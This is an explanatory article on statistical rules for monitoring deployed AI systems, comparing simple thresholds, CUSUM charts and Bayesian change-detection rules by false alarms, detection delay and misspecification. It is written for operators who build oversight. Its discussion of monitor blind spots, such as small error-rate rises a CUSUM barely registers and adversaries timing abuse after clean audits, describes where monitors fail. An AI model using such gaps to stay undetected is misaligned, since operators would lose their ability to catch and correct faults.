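# Simple rules and Bayesian risk models for monitoring deployed AI systems

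## What does a monitoring rule decide, and what makes one rule simpler than another?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means collecting data on its inputs, its outputs and their consequences, and using those data to decide when to intervene. Tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because users, data sources and surrounding software keep changing afterwards. The decision rule specifies what action to take in response to the data. An organisation writes it down in advance so that the response to poor results does not depend on who is on duty.

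Some rules need little more than one number, such as a rule that alerts the team if the error rate passes 5 percent. Others use a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior probability of harm, updates it with each observation and acts on the result. A Bayesian rule uses more information and needs more assumptions. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what the rule has to decide and on how one counts its mistakes.

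### From a signal to an action

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical online shop with a model that predicts which customers are about to leave. The signal is the log of page visits. A statistic reduces the signal to one number, for instance the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of this week's visits and that of a reference period (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). An alert goes out when the number passes a threshold.

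An alert might fire when visits from younger users drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's flash sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If an unannounced change to a data format has corrupted the input, the engineer should repair the pipeline. The statistic looks the same in all three cases, so the engineer needs other records, such as the pipeline's error logs and the campaign calendar, to tell them apart.

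A complete rule decides when to raise an alarm and what to do about it. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found far more on detecting problems than on connecting them to a remedy.

The mildest response is to log the alert and carry on. A team can also send doubtful outputs to a human reviewer, or block a single output with a guardrail, which is a check that allows or blocks a proposed action before the system carries it out. The heavier corrections that Naveed and colleagues list are repairing data, changing the configuration, rolling back to an earlier version, retraining, and restricting what the system may do. The 91 practitioners surveyed in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) also mentioned circuit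 breakers, which cut traffic to a failing component. The most severe response is for the operator to shut the system down.

### Errors and delay

A false alarm is an alert when nothing harmful has happened, and a miss is a harm without an alert. The rates of these two errors describe a rule well enough for a one-off judgement, such as whether to release a single reply. But most monitoring deals with a stream of observations, where a correct alarm can still come too late. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between a harmful change and the alarm. Average run length is the mean number of observations before a false alarm while nothing has changed, so longer is better.

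A monitor with a low false-alarm rate per token can still raise false alarms on most answers. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies these measures to a monitor that reads a language model's answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) to detect when the model starts making things up. An average run length of 100 tokens means a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per token. An answer in Itkin's data has about 120 tokens, so if false alarms occur independently at each token, about 70 percent of sound answers will set off the alarm at least once. Reducing that to 1 percent of answers requires a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per token.

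Fewer false alarms usually mean more misses and longer delays. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, measures this tradeoff in 48 runs, three for each of 16 diseases, with an artificial shift halfway through each run. The detector is a CUSUM, a running total of evidence for a change that resets at zero and raises an alarm when it passes a limit. With the limit at four times the standard deviation of normal operation, the CUSUM caught 41 of the 48 shifts, with a mean delay of 1.46 time windows and 59 false alarms. Doubling the limit cut the false alarms to 11 and raised the average run length from 10 windows to 52, but the CUSUM caught three fewer shifts and the mean delay rose to 2.87 windows.

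That mean covers only the shifts that the CUSUM caught, so a rule that misses the hard cases can look fast. In Itkin's experiment, the quickest detector took 11.5 tokens on average at a run length of 100, but it caught only 24 percent of the onsets. When every miss was counted as the longest possible delay, the detectors averaged between 56 and 66 tokens.

### How strong must the evidence be?

Suppose an operator has to decide once, now, whether to act. Let p be the probability that harm is under way, c_F the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake only if there is no harm, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_F. Holding back has an expected cost of p × c_M. Acting is therefore cheaper when

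p × c_M > (1 − p) × c_F, which rearranges to p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for acting is 1/11, or about 0.09. The operator should then act even on a warning that has a nine-in-ten chance of being wrong.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Each action has its own false-alarm cost and therefore its own threshold, so evidence far too weak to justify a shutdown can still justify a review. The formula assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If acting prevents only half, the 10 becomes 5 and the threshold rises to 1/6, about 0.17. The formula also covers only a single decision. An operator who can wait for another observation must weigh the value of that information against the delay.

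The larger difficulty is obtaining p, because many systems produce scores that look like probabilities but aren't. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) checked a neural network that tells vehicles from animals on 10,000 test images. Its confidence scores were far too extreme. On the correction curve they fitted, a score of 0.99 for "vehicle" corresponds to a true frequency of about 0.66, and a score of 0.09 to about 0.38. If vehicles were the harm to guard against, a threshold at a true probability of 0.09 would correspond to a raw score of roughly three in a million. An operator who applied the cost formula's threshold of 0.09 to the raw scores would not act until the true probability reached about 0.38.

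### What the probability leaves out

Labelled data can correct a score for the conditions under which the labels were collected, but they don't show whether the model behind the score has the right form or whether those conditions still hold.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes risk, ambiguity and misspecification. For an assistant that sometimes gives harmful answers, risk means that the operator knows each answer has, say, a 1 percent chance of being harmful and is unsure only how many harmful answers will occur next week. Under ambiguity, the operator doesn't know the rate, but one of the candidate values, say between 0.1 and 5 percent, is correct. The operator can put a prior over the rate and narrow it with more data. Under misspecification, no candidate model is correct. For example, harmful answers might come in bursts whenever a supplier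 changes a document template, while every candidate model treats answers as independent. More data will then make the estimated rate very precise, but the models will still not describe the bursts.

Model uncertainty includes both uncertainty about a model's parameters and the possibility that the model itself is misspecified. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021), a finance paper, acknowledges that the two are not sharply separated, but argues that uncertainty within a parametric family rarely captures the uncertainty a modeller faces. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) goes further and develops a theory of choice in which every model under consideration may be wrong.

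One detector in Itkin's experiment was a CUSUM that modelled 33 measurements per token as independent normal variables, which they were not. It took about 41 tokens to react, against 31 for a linear classifier that scored each token without accumulating evidence from earlier ones. Adding measurements made the CUSUM worse because each added its own modelling error.

The second problem is drift. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, sort it by what changes:

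- In covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays put, as when a hospital starts to serve an older population.
- In label shift the mix of correct answers changes, as in flu season.
- In concept drift the same input now has a different correct answer, for example because medical guidelines have changed.

Drift also differs in pace. It can be abrupt (an overnight software update), gradual (a slowly ageing user base) or recurring (the flu season, which is also a label shift). The pace affects which rule is suitable, because old data are misleading after an abrupt change but become useful again when a season returns.

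Changes in inputs are easier to monitor than changes in correct answers. Anyone can compare this month's inputs with last month's, but detecting a change in the correct answers requires audit labels (checked verdicts on a random sample of outputs), which cost money and arrive late. In the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, changes in input features were among the most frequently monitored properties. Concept drift, a change in the correct answers for given inputs, was the least frequently monitored, appearing in two sources. Some teams will notice it indirectly through falling accuracy, but only if they have labels.

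### Three classes of rule

Rules differ most usefully in what someone has to supply before they can run.

| Class | What the designer must supply | What it offers in return |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | A quantity to watch, a limit, a response | Ease of use, with no stated error rate |
| Error-controlled rule | The same, plus data from normal operation and a tolerated rate of false alarms or errors | A known error rate, as long as conditions match those data |
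| Bayesian risk model | A prior probability of harm or change, a model of the data with and without it, the costs of both errors | The lowest expected cost, if the prior and the model are right |

Leest and colleagues give a typical simple rule, which sends an alert when the share of premium accounts among a model's inputs changes by more than ten percent. The rule can be written without working out how often the share changes that much by chance. A tripwire is even simpler because a single occurrence of a named event triggers the response.

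The image classifier illustrates error control. Franck and colleagues feed each predicted probability and the verdict on what the image showed into a CUSUM chart, which signals when predictions stop matching outcomes. The designer chooses the smallest change worth detecting and the average run length the team will accept, which together determine the signal limit. The designer doesn't have to guess how likely a change is.

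A Bayesian rule needs that guess. Itkin describes such a rule for hallucinations but does not test it as a separate detector. The rule raises an alarm when the probability that a hallucination has begun passes a threshold. In the training data, about 0.44 percent of sound tokens were followed by a hallucinated one, and the rule uses this rate as its prior at each step. Suppose that two tokens in a row each look ten times more typical of hallucination than of sound text. The probability then rises from 0.4 percent to 4 percent after the first token and to 33 percent after the second, well above a threshold of 9 percent. If the designer had set the prior ten times too low, the same two tokens would have raised the probability to only about 5 percent, and the rule would not have raised an alarm.

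CUSUM shows an operator only one running total and one limit, but it has a theoretical result behind it that rules of thumb lack. The total is built from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with and without a change. When both probability models are correct, CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest that any rule can achieve as the permitted run length grows. Whether a rule counts as simple also depends on how someone chose its limit. Franck and colleagues note that the literature on concept drift uses the same arithmetic under another name, the Page–Hinkley test, with little or no discussion of how much the process normally varies. A team that installs this test and picks the limit by eye is running a simple rule. Conversely, a bare threshold on a confidence score becomes an error-controlled rule if the team sets it on labelled data with a procedure such as Learn then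 Test, which picks thresholds by statistical testing.

### What organisations use

Monitoring in practice relies mostly on thresholds. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, respondents relied heavily on them for model performance and drift, and often used them for slow response times. Respondents also complained that setting alert thresholds was laborious and that false alarms wore them out. About 40 percent took from three days to more than a week to find and fix a problem, so a detector that saves an hour may change little in practice. The sample was small and leaned towards small teams, but the 2026 review of the literature also found threshold checks among the most prominent detection techniques, alongside distance measures, fixed validation rules and language models acting as judges. Its classification of detection techniques has no Bayesian category.

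*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by much the same team, covers 136 sources. By a rough count of the methods for detecting drift in the input data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic appears in 19 sources, Bayesian methods in two and the cumulative sum in one. These counts cover only publications, and companies may well use methods that they don't publish.

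None of this makes thresholds the better choice. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live production. In medicine, Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9 percent of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include any plan for surveillance after deployment.

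### What a fair comparison requires

Any rule can catch more harm by raising the alarm more often, so a comparison has to hold something fixed. Itkin sets the thresholds so that all the detectors have the same average run length, then compares their delays. This works when a team is limited by how many false alarms it can handle.

The alternative is to give each type of error a weight and compare the weighted totals, where lower is better. In the *KAISEN* figures, the best limit depends on the weights. If a false alarm counts as 1, a missed shift counts as 10 and delay is ignored, a limit of four standard deviations totals 129, six totals 107 and eight totals 111. If both errors count equally, eight is best, with a total of 21 against 66 for four. If a missed shift counts as 50, four is best. Every run behind these totals contained a shift. Most deployed systems meet harmful shifts far less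 often, so false alarms would make up more of their totals.

A monitoring rule should be tuned and scored on separate data. If a designer sets its limits using the same weeks of data that are later used to score it, the score will overstate how well the rule works. This overstatement will be larger for a model with many adjustable parts than for a rule with one.

The competing rules also need the same labels and inputs. A Bayesian model that has learned from a thousand audit labels may well beat a threshold that had none, but the gain might come entirely from the labels. Itkin's results show how easily a gain can be credited to the wrong cause. The recurrent neural network with a CUSUM on top reacted in 11.5 tokens, compared with 30.8 for the linear classifier. Most of the gain, 12.9 tokens, came from replacing the linear score with a nonlinear one that still judged each token by itself,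 while accumulating evidence over time added 4.5.

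## Which rule is best when the model of the system is correct?

An operator who has fixed the false-alarm rate, as Itkin did, wants the rule with the shortest delay. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. A monitor receives observations one at a time, and their probability distribution changes at some unknown moment.

In the basic version of the problem, the designer knows both distributions, the observations are independent, and the change is sudden and permanent. Under these conditions, which rule is provably best depends on what the operator knows about when changes happen.

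For example, an AI system might get 2 percent of its outputs wrong in normal operation, until a fault raises the error rate to 6 percent. The operator collects right-or-wrong audit labels for 5 percent of outputs. An error is three times as likely after the fault as before it, so each error is evidence that the fault has occurred. A correct output is slightly less likely after the fault (0.94 against 0.98, a ratio of 0.959), so each correct output is weak evidence that the fault has not occurred.

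### CUSUM

CUSUM's running total adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + log-likelihood ratio of label n), starting from S_0 = 0.

We call the limit b. In the example, an error adds ln 3 = 1.099 to the total and a correct output subtracts 0.042, so 27 correct outputs bring the total back to zero after a single error. At a 2 percent error rate, errors come about 50 labels apart, so the total usually returns to zero before the next one. At 6 percent, they come about 17 labels apart, and the total rises.

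The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 for factory quality control. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), Page wanted a scheme that was easy to run and performed well, and did not set out to prove it optimal. Walter Shewhart's older control charts tested each measurement by itself, which is simple but slow to catch small changes. This approach does not work with right-or-wrong labels, because a rule that uses only the latest label must either raise an alarm at every error or never raise one.

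After the change, the average gain per label is 0.06 × 1.099 − 0.94 × 0.0417 = 0.0267. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D, and it measures how much evidence one observation carries on average. Dividing the limit by D gives a first estimate of the delay. With b = ln 1000 = 6.9, the delay is roughly 260 labels, or about 5,200 outputs at a 5 percent audit rate. About 200 more wrong outputs than usual will have gone out by then. (The estimate ignores the resets at zero, which help a little. A closer calculation gives about 240 labels.)

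The limit of ln 1000 comes from a general guarantee that Veeravalli and Banerjee give. With a limit of b, the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^b observations, which here is 1,000 labels. This bound is very loose in this example, where a direct calculation puts the actual mean at about 77,000 labels. A team that could accept one false alarm per 1,000 labels could set the limit near 2.7 and detect the change in about 80 labels. Using the guarantee to set the limit would triple that wait, so it is worth simulating the false-alarm rate first.

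### Shiryaev's rule

The mathematician A. N. Shiryaev worked out the Bayesian answer in the early 1960s. His rule tracks the probability p that the change has already happened. It needs one more input than CUSUM, the chance ρ that the change occurs at any given step. Each new label updates p in two stages:

q = p + (1 − p) × ρ

new p = q × L / (q × L + 1 − q)

The first line allows for a change that may have just occurred. The second applies Bayes' rule, where L is the likelihood ratio of the label, which is 3 for an error and 0.959 for a correct output. The alarm goes off when p reaches a threshold A.

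Suppose p is 0.10 and ρ is 0.001 per label, so a change comes after 1,000 labels on average. Then q is 0.1009. One error raises p to 0.25, while one correct output leaves it near 0.097. Over a long run of correct outputs, p settles at about 0.024 rather than falling to zero, because each new label adds a chance that the system has changed. Like CUSUM's reset, this floor stops a long good record from hiding a new problem.

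If the model and the prior are right, an alarm at a threshold of A = 0.9 has at most a 10 percent chance of being false. CUSUM's total does not directly give the chance that an alarm is false.

### Why waiting raises the threshold

The single-decision threshold, c_F / (c_F + c_M), ignores the option to wait for another label. Shiryaev's problem includes it, and compares the cost of stopping now with the cost of going on and deciding well later. Let λ be the cost of a false alarm, in units of one label's worth of undetected harm. The lowest achievable expected cost J(p) satisfies

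J(p) = min{ λ(1 − p), p + E[J(new p)] }.

The first term is the expected cost of stopping. The second is the expected harm while collecting one more label, plus the expected cost after that. Veeravalli and Banerjee use this equation to show that the best rule is to stop once p passes a fixed threshold.

To see how much waiting can save, suppose a false alarm is as bad as 100 labels of harm and the operator can act only now or 1,000 labels from now. A miss is then ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the single-decision threshold is 0.09. At p = 0.10 the operator should act, because the expected loss is 0.9 × 100 = 90 from acting and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from holding back.

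Now suppose the operator can keep auditing and act at any time. For simplicity, assume that the harm is either already under way or won't start in this period. A CUSUM with a limit of ln 100 detects the harm after about 150 labels. If there is no harm, it has about a 12 percent chance of a false alarm within 1,000 labels. The expected loss is 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 0.12 × 100, or about 26. Acting at once would have had an expected loss more than three times as large. The option to wait reduces the expected loss from holding back but doesn't change the expected loss from acting, so the operator needs stronger evidence to justify acting.

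This argument holds only if the harm builds up gradually. If the whole loss could occur before the next label arrives, waiting has no value and the single-decision threshold applies again.

### What each rule minimises

Each rule is optimal for a different problem. The table also includes the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which is the limit of Shiryaev's rule as ρ goes to zero. It tracks R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) × L and needs no prior.

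| Rule | Assumption about when the change comes | Constraint on false alarms | What the rule minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiryaev | A known, constant chance at each step, whatever the data | Probability that the alarm comes before the change | Average delay |
| CUSUM | None | Mean time to a false alarm | Average delay for the worst change time and the worst data before it |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | No moment more likely than another | Mean time to a false alarm | Average delay for a change that comes after long operation and many false alarms |

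*Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) introduced CUSUM's criterion and proved that CUSUM is nearly optimal when false alarms are very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for the problem without a prior. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any false-alarm level.

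CUSUM is slowest to detect a change that occurs when its total is at zero, so the 260 labels in the example are a worst case. If the total is already at 2 when the change occurs, CUSUM detects it about 75 labels sooner.

Many statisticians regard Lorden's criterion as too pessimistic, because it assumes both the worst moment for the change and the most unhelpful data before it. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, prefer Moshe Pollak's criterion, which assumes the worst moment but averages over the earlier data. The best rule under this criterion proved harder to find. *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, by Pollak, derived a nearly optimal rule as a limit of Bayesian rules, but there was no general solution at a given false-alarm level until Tajer (2026), *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*. Tajer's optimal rule resembles Shiryaev–Roberts,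 but its alarm limit and the amount it adds at each step may vary over time. For one model with yes-or-no observations, like the audit labels here, Tajer proves that this rule strictly beats every version of Shiryaev–Roberts with a constant alarm limit. When false alarms are rare enough, CUSUM does about as well as any rule under Pollak's criterion too.

Lorden's pessimism is arguably sometimes realistic. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, points out that Shiryaev's and Pollak's criteria both assume that the timing of the change does not depend on the data so far. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain his result in terms of an adversary. Lorden's measure of delay is the right one if the adversary chooses when to strike after seeing the same observations as the monitor, and Pollak's is right if the adversary knows only how the detector performs. A user who waits for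 a run of clean audits before starting to abuse a system fits Lorden's measure, while a supplier's scheduled software update is closer to Shiryaev's assumption.

Moustakides also warns that simulations which place the change at an arbitrary moment are likely to favour rules built on this assumption. The *KAISEN* experiment is a test of this kind, because the shift comes halfway through every run.

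### How much a plain threshold gives up

An operator who knows which rule is optimal still doesn't know how much slower a simpler rule would be. Suppose the team collects audit labels in batches of 100 and raises an alarm if a batch contains six or more errors. At the normal error rate, about 1.6 percent of batches trigger an alarm, so false alarms come about 6,500 labels apart. After the change, 56 percent of batches trigger one, and detection takes about 180 labels on average if the change coincides with the start of a batch. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate has a limit of about 4.4 and takes about 145 labels to detect the change.

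CUSUM is therefore about a fifth faster. At a 5 percent audit rate, it detects the change 700 outputs sooner, which saves about 28 extra errors. That could matter a great deal in a hospital but hardly at all in a shop. The batch rule comes this close because 100 labels happens to be a good batch size for detecting a jump in the error rate from 2 to 6 percent. With batches of 1,000, the team would wait an average of 500 labels just for the current batch to finish.

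### What the prior adds

Knowing how often changes occur helps Shiryaev's rule in a way that theory can measure. As the permitted level of false alarms α becomes very small, Veeravalli and Banerjee give the delay as

|ln α| / D without a prior, and |ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|) with one.

Each label adds D units of evidence on average, and the prior adds another |ln(1 − ρ)| for the passage of time. In the example, D is 0.0267 and ρ is 0.001, so the prior adds 0.001. Making false alarms ten times rarer then adds 83 labels to the delay with the prior and 86 without it. If changes were ten times as frequent (ρ = 0.01), the added delay with the prior would fall to 63 labels.

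These formulas are better for such comparisons than for predicting a delay. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, where the mean of the data shifts by one standard deviation, the formula gives a delay of about 15 observations, but the average delay was 18.6. α is also the probability of a false alarm when there is a prior, but the rate of false alarms when there isn't.

When ρ is large compared with D, the prior matters more than the data. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that in the extreme case the operator can stop at a date fixed in advance, when the prior probability that no change has yet happened falls below α. With ρ = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the operator would intervene every 2,300 labels without looking at any of them. This would be a poor choice in the example, where the labels carry far more information than in the extreme case.

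A prior can also reduce the amount of auditing needed. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of Shiryaev's rule with a second, lower threshold. While p is below this threshold, the monitor takes no observations, and p rises slowly through the first stage of the update alone. Observation resumes once p passes the lower threshold. In their simulations with normally distributed data, this version's delay stayed within 10 percent of the full rule's even when it cut the number of observations by more than half. It also did substantially better than skipping observations on a schedule fixed in advance.

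### When nobody knows how often changes occur

A CUSUM user who doesn't know ρ can still set the limit, but can't tell how much to trust an alarm. At a limit of 6.9, false alarms come 77,000 labels apart. If real changes come every 1,000 labels, only about one alarm in 78 is false. If they come once in a million labels, the same monitor with the same limit gives about 13 false alarms for every real one. The frequency of changes therefore matters more for deciding how drastic the response to an alarm should be than for detecting changes quickly.

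Shiryaev's rule needs a value for ρ, and a wrong value has much the same effect as a misplaced limit. The odds of a change, p / (1 − p), are roughly ρ times a quantity that depends mainly on the data. If the designer sets ρ ten times too low, the rule needs ten times as much evidence from the data before it raises an alarm, which takes about 86 more labels. If ρ is too high, the rule gives more false alarms. Suppose the designer assumes one change per 1,000 labels and sets A at 0.9, expecting at most one alarm in ten to be false. If the true frequency is one change per million labels, the rule will give a false alarm about every 13,000 labels, or nearly 80 for every real change, and will display a probability of 0.9 or more each time.

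An operator with records of past changes can estimate ρ from them. Karunamuni and Zhang study a rule of this sort for a partly known prior in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change*. For a new system with no such records, the operator can use Shiryaev–Roberts, which doesn't need a value for ρ. Polunchenko and colleagues report that how far this rule falls short of the best possible performance depends on the true pattern of changes. If the chance of a change stays constant, the rule falls short even when false alarms are very rare. If long quiet periods are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" prior), the passage of time carries almost no information, and the shortfall disappears as false alarms become ever rarer.

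The new error rate may also be unknown. The monitor can estimate it from the data at every step and use the estimate in the likelihood ratio, or it can average the likelihood ratio over a prior for the new rate. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, when false alarms are very rare, both methods come as close to the best possible delay as a rule that is given the new rate. However, both require the monitor to keep past observations, or at least a window of them, instead of a single running total.

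A simpler option is to keep the ordinary CUSUM and design it for the smallest rise worth catching. With the limit at 6.9, a CUSUM designed for a rise to 4 percent would take about 310 labels to detect a jump to 6 percent, compared with 260 for one designed for a jump to 6 percent.

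## Why can a rule that ignores information do better than one that uses it?

CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule are optimal when the designer knows the system's error rates before and after a fault. In practice the designer has to estimate those rates, often from a few hundred audit labels, and each estimate adds error to the rule. A rule that leaves out a quantity avoids the error of estimating it, but makes mistakes when that quantity matters.

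### Bias, variance and noise

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use a standard formula from statistics to explain why rules of thumb can predict well. For squared errors,

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

If many teams each drew a sample of the same size and fit the same kind of model to it, they would get different results. Bias is the gap between the average of their fitted models and the truth. Variance is how far the individual models scatter around that average. Noise is randomness in the outcomes themselves, which no model can predict.

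Gigerenzer and Brighton invent a town whose temperature follows a cubic curve over the year, and fit polynomials to samples of 30 noisy readings. A quadratic predicts new readings better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can match the true curve. The degree-10 polynomial does worse because it also fits the noise in each sample. For real London temperatures, a degree-4 polynomial predicted best, although higher degrees always fitted the sample more closely.

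### Twenty user groups

Suppose an operator wants to know an AI system's error rate in each of 20 user groups. The true rates have a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the operator has 25 audit labels per group.

The obvious method is to estimate each group's error rate separately. These estimates are unbiased, but with 25 labels per group their standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 25), or 4.4 percentage points. Five or six groups will show no errors, and two or three will show error rates of 12 percent or more, even though hardly any group has a true rate above 7 percent. An alert set at 10 percent would fire for those two or three.

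A simpler method uses the pooled rate from all 500 labels as the estimate for every group. This estimate is biased for any group whose rate differs from the average, but its variance is small, and the typical error falls to 1.38 points.

A Bayesian model can combine a group's observed rate with the pooled rate. It treats the groups' true rates as draws from a common distribution with standard deviation s, and estimates each one as a weighted average of the two. The weight on the observed rate is s² / (s² + v), where v is the sampling variance of that rate. If s is 1 percentage point, the pooled rate is 5 percent and the group has 25 labels, v is about 19 and the weight is 0.05. A group with an observed rate of 12 percent then gets an estimate of about 5.35 percent.

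The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the square root of the average squared distance from the true rate) for different amounts of data. The last two rows give the error for a Bayesian designer who assumed the wrong spread.

| Method | 25 labels per group | 475 labels | 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 4.4 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| One pooled rate | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
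| Bayesian, right spread (1 point) | 1.36 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Bayesian, spread too wide (5 points) | 2.64 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Bayesian, spread too narrow (0.2 points) | 1.38 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

With little data, the pooled rate has much lower error than separate estimates. The two have equal error at about 475 labels per group, and beyond that the pooled rate does worse because of its bias. The Bayesian model with the right spread has the lowest error in every column, but with 25 labels its error is only 0.02 points below that of the pooled rate.

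With 25 labels, the Bayesian model loses that small lead to the pooled rate if its designer assumes a spread of more than about 1.45 points. The data are little help in choosing the spread, because the observed rates have a variance of about 20 squared points, of which sampling alone accounts for 19, and the total varies by about 7 from one sample to the next. The designer has to get the spread from older data or from judgement.

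Average error is also a poor basis for choosing a method to find one bad group, because a method with a low average error can still miss that group. Suppose a fault pushes one group's true error rate to 15 percent, and 4 of its 25 labels are errors. The pooled rate barely moves. The Bayesian model with a 1-point spread estimates the group's rate at about 6 percent, give or take 1.4 points, because its bell-shaped distribution gives a rate of 15 percent almost no probability. Only the separate estimate, at 16 percent, points to the problem, though its typical error is 7 points.

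### The case for heuristics

Gigerenzer and Brighton claim that using more information can reduce accuracy, even when information and computing time are freely available. This is a stronger claim than the usual defense of rules of thumb, which is that they save effort but lose some accuracy.

Their main evidence concerns choices between two options based on several cues (pieces of evidence). One heuristic, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each option without weighting them. Another, take-the-best, goes through the cues in order of validity (how often a cue is right when it favours one option) and chooses the option favoured by the first cue that distinguishes the two. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison on 20 data sets, including one on which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Both heuristics predicted new cases more accurately on average than multiple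 regression, although regression fitted the training cases better. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while the other two methods used 7.7.

Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a test on a task similar to monitoring. Some retail managers treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. In the test, this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model of buying behaviour did.

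One explanation for the advantage of take-the-best is that it ignores how cues depend on one another. On the task of judging which of two cities is larger, a version that recalculates each cue's validity in light of the earlier cues did worse than take-the-best, and about as well as decision trees and other complex methods. An earlier study of this task found the complex methods ahead when the training sample was large, but it scored the methods partly on their own training cases. A reanalysis on new cases put take-the-best ahead at every sample size.

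Gigerenzer and Brighton acknowledge that the advantage depends on the environment. They built two artificial environments in which take-the-best has no bias. Take-the-best beat the refined version in one and lost to it in the other, and variance explained almost all of the difference both times. A heuristic can therefore have the right form for a problem and still lose to another method.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

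Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that heuristics can beat regression but reject the explanation. They argue that ordinary regression is a poor benchmark because it has in effect no prior, so its estimates depend too heavily on the data.

Parpart and colleagues start from ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, and a stronger prior means a larger penalty. They also fix the direction of each cue in advance, so that a better league position, for example, can only count in a team's favour. As the prior grows stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero and their ratios approach one. Only these ratios matter in a choice between two options, so in the limit the model counts cues, as tallying does. In a second model, the prior suppresses only the information about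 how cues vary together. They show that this model becomes take-the-best in the limit, if it decides by its single strongest output. With a very weak prior, both models become forms of ordinary regression.

The same pattern holds for the user groups. A Bayesian model that assumes zero spread between the groups' true rates gives the pooled rate, and one that assumes infinite spread gives a separate estimate for each group.

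Parpart and colleagues then ran their models on the same 20 data sets. A prior of intermediate strength did best in every data set, and in the first model this held at every size of training sample. When the models were given the direction of each cue in advance, even ordinary regression beat tallying. Heuristics beat regression only when both had to learn the directions from the data, so part of the heuristics' earlier success came from regression's errors about direction. Sample size also mattered. In data on house prices, take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100.

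These results undermine the idea that discarding information helps in itself, but they are less decisive for someone who has to choose a rule today. Parpart and colleagues plotted accuracy on test cases for every strength of prior, so the best strength was known only after testing. An operator has to pick one beforehand, and the user groups show that a plausible guess can do worse than the extreme strength.

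One compromise is to use the heuristic as a starting point. *Robust priors for regularized regression* fits a heuristic to the training data, then shrinks the regression weights towards the heuristic's weights instead of towards zero. A monitoring team could similarly start from its existing checklist and adjust the weights only as far as the data justify.

Parpart and colleagues attach a condition to their claim that more information always helps: the Bayesian model must be correctly specified.

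### When every candidate is wrong

The CUSUM in the earlier example, designed to detect a rise in the error rate from 2 to 6 percent, adds 1.0986 to its total for each error and subtracts 0.0417 for each correct output. The total therefore drifts upward only if the true error rate exceeds 0.0417 / (1.0986 + 0.0417), or about 3.65 percent.

If a fault raises the rate to 3 percent, the total drifts down, and an alarm comes only when errors cluster by chance. With the limit at 6.9, the alarm takes about 3,500 labels on average, compared with 240 for a rise to 6 percent. At a 5 percent audit rate, the smaller fault causes about 700 extra errors before the alarm and the larger one about 200. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 3 percent, with the same false-alarm rate, would detect it after about 1,800 labels. Doubling the limit roughly doubles the delay at 6 percent but makes the delay at 3 percent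 about fifteen times as long.

A Bayesian model with the same two candidates can become confident in a wrong error rate. Suppose the true rate is 3 percent and the operator has 2,000 labels, 60 of them errors. If the two candidates start with equal probability, the posterior odds are about three million to one in favor of the normal 2 percent rate. But at 2 percent, 2,000 labels should contain about 40 errors, and 60 is about three standard deviations above that.

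The model gives this result because a posterior compares the candidates only with one another. As data accumulate, it concentrates on the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. When the true rate is 3 percent, the divergence is 0.0022 per label for the 2 percent candidate and 0.0097 for the 6 percent candidate, so each label adds 0.0075 on average to the log odds for "normal". This does no damage if the operator would ignore a rise to 3 percent. If such a rise matters, more labels tend to increase the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer.

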